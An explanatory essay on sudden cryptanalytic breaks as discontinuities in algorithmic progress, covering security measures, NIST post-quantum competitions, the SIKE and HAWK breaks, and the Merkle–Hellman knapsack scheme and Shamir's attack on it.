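# Sudden Cryptanalytic Breaks as Discontinuities in Algorithmic Progress

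## What it means to break a cryptographic scheme

A cryptographic scheme is a published set of algorithms that keeps data secret or proves who produced it. Attackers may know everything about the scheme except a secret key, and the scheme counts as secure if defeating it would take more computation than anyone can perform. The usual measure is *bits of security*, the base-2 logarithm of the number of operations that the best known attack needs, so 128 bits means about 2^128 operations. A *break* is an attack that needs far fewer operations than the designers claimed, and it is a *practical break* if someone can run it against real keys.

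Some breaks come with very little notice. In 2022 researchers published an attack on SIKE, a scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack took about an hour on a standard PC, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026). It was possible because the attackers had a better algorithm, not a faster computer.

People who forecast AI care whether one mathematical idea can suddenly let software do something that was infeasible, and how often that happens, because AI systems are also software and improve partly through better algorithms. Some forecasters expect AI capability to rise fairly smoothly through many small improvements, while others think a few insights could take AI from roughly human level to far beyond it in a short time.

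Cryptography is a convenient place to look for such jumps because researchers quantify the resources an attack needs, and others can often check the figure. The blog Cryptography Engineering points out in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* that if an attack runs in a few hours, anyone can run the code to see whether it recovers keys.

### Four kinds of scheme

A *symmetric cipher* uses the same secret key to encrypt and to decrypt. Phones use one, usually AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard), to encrypt their storage. A *hash function* turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length, without using a key. A software site can publish the hash of a file so that users can check their download against it. That check becomes unreliable once somebody can produce *collisions*, which are pairs of different inputs with the same output.

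*Public-key encryption* uses two keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. Browsers use this to agree on a secret with websites they have never contacted before. With a *digital signature*, the holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone can verify the signature with the public key. A phone checks a signature before it installs a software update.

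Symmetric ciphers and hash functions are deliberately designed to avoid simple mathematical structure. Public-key encryption can't avoid it, because it needs a calculation that is easy to do but infeasible to reverse without a secret. Only a handful of mathematical problems meet this requirement, including factoring large numbers, computing discrete logarithms (recovering the exponent from a power), and certain problems about lattices and error-correcting codes. The structure that makes these problems useful also gives an attacker something to work with. Avoiding such structure doesn't guarantee security either, and the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 have both been broken.

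### Hardness is a conjecture

Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard. In 1995 the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, summarized in AI Frontiers, that are all consistent with what mathematicians can prove. Modern cryptography is impossible in three of them. In the fourth, Minicrypt, some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which is enough for symmetric ciphers, hash functions and signatures but not for public-key encryption. In the fifth, Cryptomania, public-key encryption is possible too. Most researchers think we live in one of the last two. The evidence for Cryptomania is that nobody has published a fast algorithm that solves the handful of problems above on a non-quantum computer, which is evidence about human effort as much as about mathematics. The AI Frontiers article is a commentary arguing that AI might find such algorithms,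 but it concedes that breaking one scheme is much easier than showing that every scheme is breakable.

Many schemes come with a "security proof", a term that can mislead because the designers prove only a *reduction*, which is a way to turn any successful attack on the scheme into a method for solving some underlying problem. The scheme is secure if that problem is hard. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) notes in *Security (Evaluation Criteria)* that such proofs generally depend on unproven assumptions, but it values them because they can rule out common classes of attack and tie a new scheme to an older, better studied problem.

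In practice, designers set key sizes by taking the best known attack, working out how the computation it needs grows with key size, picking a size that puts that computation just out of reach, and adding a margin. A larger margin makes the scheme slower, so there is pressure to keep it small. Bernstein (2024), in *Cryptographic Competitions*, describes how this pressure affected NIST's choice of AES. The two leading candidates, Rijndael and Serpent, both encrypt by repeating a scrambling step called a round. Eli Biham, one of Serpent's designers, proposed minimums of 8 rounds for Rijndael, which uses 10 with a 128-bit key, and 17 for Serpent, which uses 32. NIST called Rijndael's margin "adequate" and Serpent's "high", but it picked Rijndael, and its only complaints about Serpent concerned performance.

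That bet has held up so far. Cryptography Engineering describes an attack on a 7-round version of AES that Anthropic published in 2026. The attack takes 2^89 operations and requires the key's owner to encrypt 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker. It improves on the previous result of this kind, from 2013, by a modest constant factor.

Lattice schemes have held up less well. According to the cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), a 2010 paper proposed lattices of dimension 256 and estimated that an attack would take about 2^150 operations. A long series of papers, rather than a single discovery, lowered that estimate by a few bits each, and FrodoKEM, which builds on the 2010 proposal, had to use much larger dimensions. Designers can handle such gradual losses by increasing sizes, but a sudden break removes the whole security margin at once, before anyone can respond.

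### Generic and structural attacks

A *generic attack* works on any scheme of a given type, regardless of its internal design. The simplest is to try every key, which takes up to 2^k attempts for a k-bit key. A generic attack on hash functions is to hash different inputs until two outputs match, which is called a collision. If the outputs are n bits long and look random, each pair matches with probability 2^(−n). Since 2^(n/2) outputs form about 2^(n−1) pairs, a collision becomes likely after roughly 2^(n/2) attempts. A hash function therefore needs 256 bits of output to give 128 bits of security against collisions.

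Discrete logarithms also have a square-root attack. Suppose a group (a set of elements with an addition rule) has N elements, and the attacker knows G and the sum of s copies of G, written sG, and wants to find s. Let m be about √N, so that s = a + bm for some a and b no larger than m. The attacker stores aG for every possible a, then repeatedly subtracts mG from sG until the result appears in the stored list. The position in the list gives a, and the number of subtractions gives b. The attack takes about 2√N steps and works in any group, so a scheme of this type needs a group of around 2^256 elements to reach 128 bits of security.

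Designers can calculate how much computation all of these generic attacks need when they design a scheme, and no choice of parameters makes the scheme harder to break than the generic attack allows. A *structural attack* exploits mathematics particular to the scheme, and the computation it needs depends on the best method anyone has found so far. On ordinary computers, surprise breaks come from structural attacks.

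Attacks also differ in what they achieve. *Key recovery* means finding a scheme's secret key, or an equivalent one, from public information, and is the most damaging result for a scheme that has such a key. A *distinguisher* only tells a scheme's public data apart from random data. This does no direct harm, but it shows that the scheme has a pattern its designers hoped to avoid.

### How fast the cost of an attack grows

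Cryptographers classify attacks by how fast the number of operations grows with the key size n. In a *polynomial*-time attack, the number is at most a fixed power of n. In a *quasipolynomial*-time attack, the exponent itself grows as a power of the logarithm of n. The number grows faster in a *subexponential* attack, but still more slowly than in any *exponential* attack, where each extra bit of key multiplies it by a constant factor. The operation counts below use one simple formula for each rate.

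| Growth rate | Formula | n = 100 | n = 200 | n = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | n^3 | 2^20 | 2^23 | 2^26 |
| Quasipolynomial | n^(log₂ n) | 2^44 | 2^58 | 2^75 |
| Subexponential | 2^(5√n) | 2^50 | 2^71 | 2^100 |
| Exponential | 2^n | 2^100 | 2^200 | 2^400 |

At a billion operations per second, the polynomial attack on a 400-bit key finishes in under a tenth of a second. The quasipolynomial attack on a 200-bit key takes about 12 years, and the subexponential attack on a 400-bit key takes about 40 trillion years.

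Doubling the key size squares the running time of the exponential attack but multiplies that of the polynomial attack by only eight. This difference determines whether longer keys can make a broken scheme secure again. If a new attack cuts the work from 2^n to 2^(n/2) operations, users can restore the original security level by doubling n, though the scheme will run more slowly. If a new attack runs in polynomial time, longer keys slow down honest users almost as much as they slow down the attacker, and the scheme usually has to be abandoned.

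Growth rates describe how attacks compare only once n is large enough, which can mean very large. If the 5 in the subexponential formula were a 1, that attack would take 2^10, 2^14 and 2^20 operations at the three key sizes, far fewer than the quasipolynomial attack. The quasipolynomial attack would be faster only when n exceeds 65,536. A much better growth rate may therefore not threaten any key in actual use. A scheme can also be broken in practice without any change in growth rate.

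### Public evaluation

Since no one can prove hardness, the field relies on many capable people trying and failing to break a scheme. The practice goes back to the early 1970s, when the National Bureau of Standards, NIST's predecessor, invited outsiders to submit algorithms for what became the Data Encryption Standard. Until then, according to NIST, cryptography had been mostly the business of military and intelligence organisations.

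NIST (2016) describes how its open competitions work. The agency publishes draft criteria, takes comments, and then calls for submissions from anywhere in the world. In each round, researchers attack the candidates and present their results at a conference. NIST then names the surviving candidates and publishes its reasons. About five candidates usually reach the last round. Schneier (2022), who took part in the AES and SHA-3 competitions, likens them to "demolition derbies" in *NIST's Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*.

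*Post-quantum schemes* run on ordinary computers but have to resist attackers with quantum ones. NIST defined five security categories for them. Category 1 requires that an attack take at least as much computation as searching for a 128-bit AES key, which NIST estimated at 2^143 logic gates on a classical computer, or 2^128 keys at about 2^15 gates each. Category 2 is based on collision search on a 256-bit hash function, at 2^146 gates, and category 5 on search for a 256-bit AES key, at 2^272. NIST made the categories broad because it expected estimates of security to be quite uncertain. It also recommended that submitters offer at least one parameter set above category 3 as a hedge against breakthroughs in cryptanalysis.

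NIST is evaluating additional signature schemes. It took 14 candidates into the second round, and in December 2025 Liu (2025), writing for NIST in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, was still encouraging people to attack them. After 18 months of study, nine advanced to a third round in May 2026, which NIST expects to last about two more years (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). The nine belong to five mathematical families, which limits the damage one new idea can do. The team behind HAWK, one of the nine, has since withdrawn it, according to NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures*.

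A scheme that survives one round of such a process can still be broken later. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) studied the 69 schemes that entered NIST's first post-quantum contest in 2017, counting a scheme as broken if its smallest parameter set was known to be easier to attack than AES-128. Cryptanalysts broke 20 of them during the first round. When he announced the paper that November, Bernstein (2023) reported that 48% of all the submissions had been broken by then, as had 25% of those still unbroken after the first round and 36% of those that NIST selected for the second.

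The last two figures are awkward for NIST, although Bernstein is a longstanding critic of the agency. His criterion also treats a scheme that misses the target by a few bits the same as one that is completely broken, and it ignores later repairs. Even so, one in four schemes that had already survived a round of public attack failed in under five years, so breaks of new public-key schemes are fairly common. Older and more heavily studied schemes presumably do better, but we can't estimate how much better from these numbers.

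### Scheme, problem and code

News reports use the word "broken" for three different events. The first is an error in software. The cr.yp.to blog reports that the reference software for ML-KEM, the encryption standard selected in NIST's contest under its earlier name, Kyber, went through three rounds of emergency patches because attackers could learn secrets by timing how long the code ran. The blog rightly insists that such flaws harm users as much as mathematical ones do, but a patch removes them without changing the scheme. Coding errors fall outside the question here because they don't show whether a mathematical idea can suddenly make an infeasible computation feasible.

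The second event is a break of the scheme itself, with the code correct and the underlying problem still hard. This can happen when a reduction is loose, meaning that the theorem leaves room for the scheme to be many bits weaker than the problem. FrodoKEM depends on learning with errors, the lattice problem of recovering a secret from linear equations with small random errors added. The cr.yp.to blog describes an attack on one version of FrodoKEM that exploits the looseness without solving this problem. If people send 2^40 encrypted messages to a single public key, a large computation that is feasible today will decrypt one of them. FrodoKEM's maintainers relabelled that version as suitable for short-lived keys and issued a revised version.

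The third event is the discovery of a fast algorithm for the hard problem. It has the widest reach because it breaks every scheme that relies on the problem being hard. Peter Shor found such an algorithm for factoring in 1994. Although nobody had the quantum computer it requires, cryptographers began looking for replacement schemes almost immediately.

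## Measuring the size of a break

Bits of security are the best available unit for comparing breaks of different schemes. If the best attack on a scheme took 2^128 operations and a new one takes 2^90, the scheme has lost 38 bits and the new attack needs 2^38 times fewer operations. The scale is logarithmic, so a loss of ten bits always means about a thousand times fewer operations, whether the scheme started at 128 bits or at 60. Researchers use the same scale for ciphers, hash functions and public-key schemes.

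Designers also publish a forecast of how hard their schemes will be to break, which few other technologies have. NIST, for example, asked everyone who entered its post-quantum contest to assign each parameter set to one of five security categories. Because this happens before the attacks, nobody can pick a flattering baseline after a break.

### From bits to years

To judge the size of a 38-bit loss, we need to know how fast attacks normally improve. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, measures jumps in years of normal progress. It takes the record on some measure, such as the height of the tallest building, and calculates its average yearly growth up to the last record. It then divides the new jump by that rate and subtracts the years that have passed since the last record. In the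 group's example, the record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. A new development raises it to 800. The jump of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate but took 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

Because the measure subtracts elapsed time, a century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of progress doesn't count as a discontinuity. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least 10 years and large if it is at least 100. The calculation needs at least two earlier data points, and someone must judge where the trend starts and whether it is linear or exponential. If the earlier record is sparse or erratic, an ordinary advance can look like a jump, so the group reserves "robust" for clear departures from an established trend.

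For the work an attack requires, the natural rate of progress is in bits per year. Many schemes have too short a history to estimate this rate, but the falling price of computing can be used instead. If that price halves every 18 months, an attacker who waits gains one bit in that time. The size of a break in years is then how long someone with the old algorithm would have had to wait for hardware to deliver the same saving. Hardware prices fall more or less continuously, so there are no elapsed years to subtract. The 18-month halving time is a convention, and with a halving time of two years every figure below would be a third larger.

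### SIKE and HAWK converted

SIKEp434, the smallest version of SIKE with a NIST category, uses a prime number p of about 434 bits. In *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, Castryck and Decru (2023) put the best earlier generic attack at about p^(1/4), or 2^108.5, steps on an ordinary computer. Their own attack uses extra information that the two parties exchange, and it initially took about an hour on one processor core. At three billion cycles a second, that is 1.1 × 10^13 cycles, or about 2^43. The work required therefore fell by about 65 bits, which would take 98 years at one halving every 18 months.

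NIST's category 1, to which SIKEp434 belonged, requires that an attack take at least about 2^143 gates. If that minimum is used as the baseline instead, the fall is 100 bits, or 150 years of progress.

The two results differ mainly because they count different things as one operation. Each step of the generic attack computes a map between two elliptic curves, which takes many processor cycles. The p^(1/4) figure also leaves out the time needed to access an enormous memory. Both simplifications make the old attack look easier than it was, so 65 bits probably understates the size of the break.

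The 100-bit figure has the opposite fault, because it counts each processor cycle as one gate. A gate is a single logical operation on a bit or two, and a processor core performs many of them in each cycle. In a reply to Perlner's *Update on category 1 security* (2020), a forum post on behalf of NIST's team, Bernstein estimated that one floating-point multiplication uses as much energy as 2^14 bit operations. If every cycle of the SIKE attack counts as 2^14 gates, the attack takes 2^57 gates and the fall shrinks to 86 bits, or 129 years. Even that figure uses a baseline that was only the minimum SIKE had to meet. It seems safe to say that the jump was equivalent to about a century or more of cheaper hardware, but not to give a much more precise figure.

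The jump for HAWK-256 was smaller. HAWK's designers published this reduced version of their signature scheme as a challenge to attackers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports a new attack that lowered the work needed to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a drop of 26 bits, or 39 years at 18 months per bit.

The technical paper, *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026), gives slightly different numbers. It estimates the attack's work from its most demanding step, a search for the shortest vector in a lattice. Under a rule of thumb called Core-SVP, one such search in β dimensions takes 2^(0.292β) operations. The new attack reduces β from 211 to 129, which lowers the estimate from 2^62 to 2^38 operations. A more detailed model that counts gates gives 2^74 before the new attack and 2^52 after it. The difference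 between two estimates from the same model varies much less between models than either estimate does. Here the two models' estimates for the new attack differ by 14 bits, but the reductions are 24 and 22 bits, or 36 and 33 years.

Mixing an estimate with a measurement is riskier. SC Magazine UK's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* reports that the attack ran for about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. At three billion cycles a second per core, this comes to 2^52 cycles, far more than the advertised 2^38 operations. Comparing the measured cycles with the old estimate of 2^64, as in the SIKE calculation, would give a fall of only 12 bits, or 18 years. An error of this size would matter little for SIKE, but it removes about half of the jump for HAWK-256.

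### The size depends on the key

The same attack can be a modest discontinuity for one version of a scheme and a large one for another. Straznickas and Weis estimate that their attack lowers the number of gates needed to break HAWK-512 from 2^150 to 2^108, and HAWK-1024 from 2^288 to 2^182. *Beyond LWE* (2026) repeats these figures in its review of post-quantum assumptions. The reductions are 42 and 106 bits, or 63 and 159 years of progress at 1.5 years per bit. The attack still takes exponential time, but it roughly halves the dimension of the search, so larger versions lose more bits of security.

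With a polynomial-time attack, the gap grows without limit as the parameters grow. Castryck and Decru later ran a faster version of their attack program on all four SIKE parameter sets that had a NIST category. The table lists their running times, converted into cycles as before, next to p^(1/4).

| Version | Generic attack (bits) | Running time of new attack | New attack (bits) | Fall (bits) | Years |
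|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIKEp434 | 108.5 | 10 minutes | 40.7 | 68 | 102 |
| SIKEp503 | 125.8 | 20 minutes | 41.7 | 84 | 126 |
| SIKEp610 | 152.5 | 55 minutes | 43.2 | 109 | 164 |
| SIKEp751 | 187.8 | 3 hours 15 minutes | 45.0 | 143 | 214 |

Moving from the smallest version to the largest adds 79 bits to the work required by the generic attack but only about 4 bits to that required by the new one. A larger prime would have produced a larger "jump" from the same mathematics. For breaks of this kind, the change from exponential to polynomial time is more informative than any number of years. In the first row, better programming alone moved SIKEp434 from 98 years to 102, so the 100-year threshold means little for a borderline case.

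### Memory, communication and data

An operation count usually leaves out the cost of storing and moving data. Perlner describes how NIST's team tried to price all three. Performing 2^143 bit operations on custom hardware would cost about 2^64 dollars, mostly for energy, and would use roughly as much energy as solar panels covering the Earth's whole surface would collect in 500 years. The team estimated that the same budget would maintain only 2^95 to 2^100 bits of memory over that time, and would pay for fetching 2^105 to 2^120 bits from random places in it. An attack with far fewer than 2^143 operations can therefore cost just as much if it keeps fetching data from a huge memory.

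Assumptions about memory can change an estimate substantially. In a reply to Perlner, Kirk Fleming computed the work needed to attack Classic McEliece, an encryption scheme built on error-correcting codes, under four such assumptions. For one parameter set, the attack took 183 bits of work if memory access added none, and 202 bits if the work per access grew with the square root of the memory's size. This 19-bit difference, which involves no new idea, equals 29 years on the hardware scale.

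Straznickas and Weis don't include memory access in their estimates either, and neither did HAWK's designers. This omission is less of a problem for a comparison than for an absolute figure. Lattice searches need more memory in higher dimensions, so including memory access would probably raise the estimate for the old attack more than for the new one and widen the gap.

An attack's data requirements can be a larger obstacle than its computation. The 2026 attack on 7-round AES is 200 to 800 times faster than its predecessor, a gain of 8 to 10 bits. But Anthropic acknowledges that the attack needs as many chosen messages as earlier work, and collecting those was already the most demanding requirement.

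### Disputed counts

Analysts who all count operations may still disagree on the total. Heiser (2024), in *McEliece security levels*, asked NIST's forum about a paper that estimated the security of the category 3 version of Classic McEliece at 191 bits. That is one bit below the 192-bit key on which category 3 is based, but 16 bits below NIST's requirement of 2^207 gates. On the hardware scale, the gap is 18 months in the first unit and 24 years in the second. With a different memory model, the same paper's estimate was 179 bits.

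Bernstein, one of the scheme's designers, replied that the formula behind the 179-bit figure was more than 10 bits too low for the work of matching two long lists. He also thought the supposed improvement was a speedup from 2013, for which his software had already counted 2^190.5 bit operations. Shintaro Narisada, answering for the paper, agreed with the comments and promised to revise it, so both sides accepted a figure near 191 bits. The designers had always said that this version reaches category 3 only if the estimate counts communication as part of the attacker's work.

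Estimates of a new attack can vary by much more. For HAWK-512, the designers assumed that the old attack makes at least 2^9 searches, whereas Straznickas and Weis proved that theirs makes at most about 2^22. The fall is 42 bits when comparing totals and 55 when comparing single searches. Straznickas and Weis also give a less rigorous estimate, closer to the designers' own methods, of about 2^81 gates for the new attack, which is a fall of 69 bits. The jump is therefore equivalent to 63, 82 or 104 years, depending on the comparison.

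### Flat trends

Dividing the size of a jump by the earlier rate of progress gives absurdly large results when that rate is close to zero. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the Eiffel Tower a discontinuity of about 10,000 years in the record for the tallest structure ever built, because that record had grown so slowly before. The discontinuity is 54 years when the tower is compared only with structures still standing at the time.

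SIKE is an extreme case. Its underlying design dates from 2011, and in 2022 the best general attack still took p^(1/4) steps. The method divides by the rate of earlier progress, which was zero for SIKE and gives no finite answer, so the calculation above used a rate from hardware instead.

Classic McEliece does have a usable history of attack improvements. For the version that Heiser asked about, Bernstein's counts are 2^202.3 and 2^198.9 for two attacks from 1988, 2^197.2 for one from 2011, 2^195.9 for one from 2012 and 2^190.5 for one from 2013. The count fell by about 12 bits in 25 years, or half a bit a year, which is a little slower than the hardware rate. At that rate, a 65-bit fall like SIKE's would take about 138 years.

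Lattice attacks also tend to improve in small steps. The forum post *Lattice Sieving Improvement and Concerns* describes a quantum algorithm from 2021 that lowered bits per dimension from 0.265 to 0.257. In 452 dimensions, the size of the old attack on HAWK-512, this saves fewer than 4 bits.

But the McEliece figures also show that a slow trend can make a modest improvement look large. Between the better attack of 1988 and the attack of 2012, the work needed to break the scheme fell by 3 bits, or 0.13 bits a year. The attack of 2013 then reduced it by another 5.4 bits. By AI Impacts' formula this is 43 years of progress in one year, a discontinuity of 42 years. Yet cheaper hardware would have given attackers the same advantage in eight years, and the scheme survived. HAWK-256, whose keys an attacker can now recover in an afternoon, had a discontinuity of 39 years or less when measured against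 the hardware trend. Years of progress are comparable only between cases that use the same kind of rate.

### Cost, practice and knowledge

A large reduction in the computation an attack needs may not make the attack practical. HAWK-1024 lost 106 bits of security, but attacking it still takes 2^182 gates, which is infeasible. HAWK-256 lost about 22 bits under the same gate model, and that was enough to make an attack practical. If the model's ratio is right, the old attack would have taken about 1,800 years on the server that ran the new one in under four hours.

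The practical importance of a break depends on whether anyone can afford the attack. Perlner thought that a category 1 attack would cost 6 to 10 orders of magnitude more than a nation state might be able to afford, which would put the limit between 2^110 and 2^123 gates. The new estimate for HAWK-512 is just below that range. At NIST's price of 2^64 dollars for 2^143 operations, 2^108 gates cost about $540 million. Memory could add greatly to this cost, and Anthropic considers the larger versions impractical to attack, but the margin is much smaller than "impractical" suggests.

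Knowledge can also advance while the best attack stays the same. *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key* (van Gent and Pulles, 2025) proved that anyone who knew a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice could halve the scheme's bits of security. Nobody had such a symmetry at the time, so HAWK's estimated security didn't change. In the McEliece case, the faster algorithm came first, in 2013, but Bernstein believes that nobody worked out how much it saved until a paper about his software ten years later.

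Designers and users often react to a known attack before it becomes practical. HAWK's team withdrew the scheme from NIST's process on 29 July 2026 (*Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families*, 2026), one day after Anthropic announced the attack. At that point, nobody had recovered a key for HAWK-512 or HAWK-1024.

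## The Merkle–Hellman knapsack scheme, 1978–1984

Sudden breaks are nearly as old as public-key cryptography. Ralph Merkle began working on one of the first two public-key encryption schemes in 1976, and he and Martin Hellman of Stanford published it in September 1978. Adi Shamir, who co-invented the other, RSA, broke the basic version of the Merkle–Hellman scheme in spring 1982, but a stronger version lasted until 1984.

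The main attraction of the Merkle–Hellman scheme was speed. Odlyzko (1990) estimates in *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems* that it could run more than 100 times faster than RSA with 500-bit numbers, mostly because it needed one modular multiplication where RSA needed over 500. However, its public keys were about 20,000 bits long, compared with 1,000 for RSA.

### Subset sum

The scheme relies on the *subset-sum* problem: given a list of whole numbers, called weights, and a target, find which of the weights add up to the target. It is also called the knapsack problem because it resembles working out which packages are in a bag from the bag's total weight.

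A generic attack can search the 2^n subsets of n weights without trying each one. It splits the list in half, stores all 2^(n/2) subset sums from the first half, subtracts each subset sum of the second half from the target, and looks for a match among the stored sums. For 100 weights this needs storage for about 2^50 sums and takes about 2^50 steps, or 36 years at a million steps a second. In 1990 Odlyzko still knew of no faster method for the general problem.

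Subset sum is also *NP-complete*. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem would yield one for every problem in NP. Mathematicians had looked for such methods for decades without success, so NP-completeness seemed better evidence of hardness than a few people's failure to break a new scheme. Hellman's collaborator Whitfield Diffie recalls in *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography* (1988) that he picked subset sum from a textbook chapter on NP-complete problems when he was looking for functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

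NP-completeness concerns only the worst case. Even if no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance of subset sum, most instances could be easy. An encryption scheme is also limited to instances that the key's owner can solve. Odlyzko cites a theorem by Gilles Brassard which implies, roughly, that if breaking such a scheme were as hard as the hardest problems in NP, two complexity classes that almost everyone believes to be different would be equal. Breaking Merkle–Hellman was therefore probably easier than solving subset sum in general.

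### Hiding an easy list

Subset sum is easy when every weight is larger than the sum of all the weights before it. Such a list, for example (2, 3, 7, 14, 30), is called *superincreasing*. If the target is 23, the weight 30 is too big to include. The 14 must be included, because the smaller weights add up to only 12. That leaves 9, which requires the 7 for the same reason. The remaining 2 is too small for the 3 but matches the 2.

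Merkle and Hellman's scheme disguises a list like this. The owner picks a modulus larger than the sum of the list, here 61, and a multiplier, here 17, then multiplies each weight by 17 and keeps the remainder after division by 61. The first two weights become 34 and 51. The third gives 119, which leaves 58, and the last two leave 55 and 22. The owner publishes (34, 51, 58, 55, 22), which is no longer superincreasing, and keeps everything else secret.

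To encrypt the message 10110, a sender adds the first, third and fourth public weights and transmits 34 + 58 + 55 = 147. The owner multiplies this by 18, which undoes the multiplication by 17 because 17 × 18 = 306 is one more than a multiple of 61. The product, 2646, leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 61. The owner then only has to solve the easy problem above, and 23 = 2 + 7 + 14 gives back 10110. An eavesdropper who knows only the public list has to find which of its weights sum to 147.

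Merkle and Hellman recommended 100 secret weights of 100 to 199 bits and a 202-bit modulus. The key's owner could also shuffle the public weights.

### Warnings before 1982

Merkle and Hellman invited attackers to begin with simplified versions of the scheme, such as one in which the modulus is known. Three months after the scheme's publication, Shamir and Zippel's *On the Security of the Merkle-Hellman Cryptographic Scheme* (1978) showed that anyone who knows the modulus can break the scheme at its recommended parameter sizes.

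The attack works on the small example too. Modulo 61, the public weight 34 equals 21 times the public weight 51. Both contain the factor 17, which cancels, so the first secret weight must also be 21 times the second. The attacker knows that both secret weights are small and computes multiples of 21 modulo 61, which are 21, 42 and then 2. The third multiple is small enough to suggest that the secret weights are 2 and 3. Dividing 34 by 2 then gives the multiplier, 17. At full size there are too many multiples to check, but the attacker can find the smallest one quickly using continued fractions, a classical method for approximating a number by simple fractions.

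This attack used only the two smallest secret weights. Shamir and Zippel didn't know how to use three or more at once, but they thought it dangerous to assume that nobody could. They recommended disguising the list several times, as Merkle and Hellman had already suggested, or using a variant by Ronald Graham and Shamir that mixes random digits into the secret weights.

People also had vaguer reasons to suspect the scheme. Every encrypted message reveals one bit of information about its contents. In the example, 51 and 55 are the only odd public weights and 147 is odd, so the message must include exactly one of them. Nobody turned this leak into an attack, but Odlyzko reports that people found it suspicious. Attackers broke several other knapsack schemes in the late 1970s. Gina Kolata's report for *Science*, copied to an online newsgroup as *Knapsack Code Broken* (1982), mentions persistent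 rumours that the US National Security Agency had never trusted knapsacks. AT&T reportedly chose a different scheme on the agency's advice.

Other evidence suggested that the scheme was secure. Merkle was confident enough to offer $100 to anyone who broke the basic version. Even Shamir, who knew the scheme's weaknesses best, argued in *The Cryptographic Security of Compact Knapsacks (Preliminary Report)* that, under certain assumptions, finding the hidden structure in a Merkle–Hellman key is as hard as solving subset sum in general.

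### Shamir's attack

Diffie dates Shamir's announcement to March 1982, but Kolata, who interviewed Shamir that May, says he found the attack on 20 April. The attack does not require knowing the modulus.

Write M for the modulus and U for the number that undoes the multiplier, so M = 61 and U = 18 in the example. For each public weight a, the product aU equals a whole number k times M, plus the secret weight b. Dividing by aM gives

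U/M − k/a = b/(aM).

The right-hand side is tiny when b is small, so k/a must be very close to U/M. In the example, U/M is 0.2951, and the fractions compare as follows.

| Public weight a | k | k/a | Secret weight b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 10 | 0.2941 | 2 |
| 51 | 15 | 0.2941 | 3 |
| 58 | 17 | 0.2931 | 7 |
| 55 | 16 | 0.2909 | 14 |
| 22 | 6 | 0.2727 | 30 |

The attacker knows only the first column, but can use the fact that the fractions nearly agree. At the recommended size, the fractions k/a for the public weights that correspond to the five smallest secret ones all lie within about 2^(−300) of U/M. Cross-multiplying two of these fractions gives two numbers of about 400 bits whose difference has only about 100 bits.

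Such close agreement is almost impossible by accident. The first k has about 2^200 possible values. Comparing the first fraction with each of the other four gives four conditions, and a random value meets each one with probability about 2^(−100). The expected number of accidental solutions is around 2^(−200), so the values of k that satisfy the conditions are almost certainly the real ones.

To find them, the attacker must solve an *integer programming* problem, which means finding whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. No polynomial-time method is known in general, but Hendrik Lenstra had recently proved that one exists for any fixed number of variables. Bi, Su and colleagues, in *A simple and efficient attack on the Merkle-Hellman knapsack cryptosystem*, identify this step as the slowest part of Shamir's attack and note that its worst-case running time grows exponentially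 with the number of variables. That number stays at five however long the key is, so the whole attack runs in polynomial time.

The values of k approximate U/M closely enough for the attack to work. In the example, any ratio between 5/17 and 13/44 works. An attacker who picks 23/78 multiplies the public weights by 23 modulo 78 and gets (2, 3, 8, 17, 38), which is superincreasing and adds up to less than 78. The same calculation turns the encrypted message 147 into 27 = 2 + 8 + 17, which again gives 10110, without revealing the owner's secret list. In *A critical analysis of the security of knapsack public-key algorithms*, Desmedt, Vandewalle and Govaerts (1984) point out that every such public key has infinitely many working secret keys.

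If the owner has shuffled the list, the attacker doesn't know which public weights to start from but can try every ordered choice of five. With 100 weights there are about nine billion such choices, though the count grows only polynomially with the number of weights. Odlyzko notes that a practical attack would use more than five weights and require only that they come from the smaller half. The attack doesn't work on every key, but Lagarias, a mathematician at Bell Labs, proved that for a fixed ratio of encrypted bits to message bits, the fraction of keys on which one version of it fails is at most a constant divided by n.

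As first described, the attack was mainly theoretical, because it relied on Lenstra's algorithm, which was so slow that nobody had implemented it by 1990. But Odlyzko realised as soon as he heard of the attack that continued fractions could replace Lenstra's algorithm for the recommended sizes. At Crypto '82 that summer, Leonard Adleman, another co-inventor of RSA, brought an Apple II computer running his own attack. The computer received a challenge on the first night and displayed the right answer at the codebreaking session, which Diffie chaired.

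### Lattice reduction and low-density attacks

The next attacks used a practical relative of Lenstra's method. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and a *basis* is a set of vectors from which we can reach every point by adding and subtracting whole copies. Every lattice of two or more dimensions has many bases. The vectors (5, 8) and (8, 13) generate all points with whole-number coordinates, but so do (1, 0) and (0, 1), which make the short vectors much easier to see. We can get from the first basis to the second by repeatedly subtracting one vector from the other, which gives (3, 5), then (2, 3), and so on.

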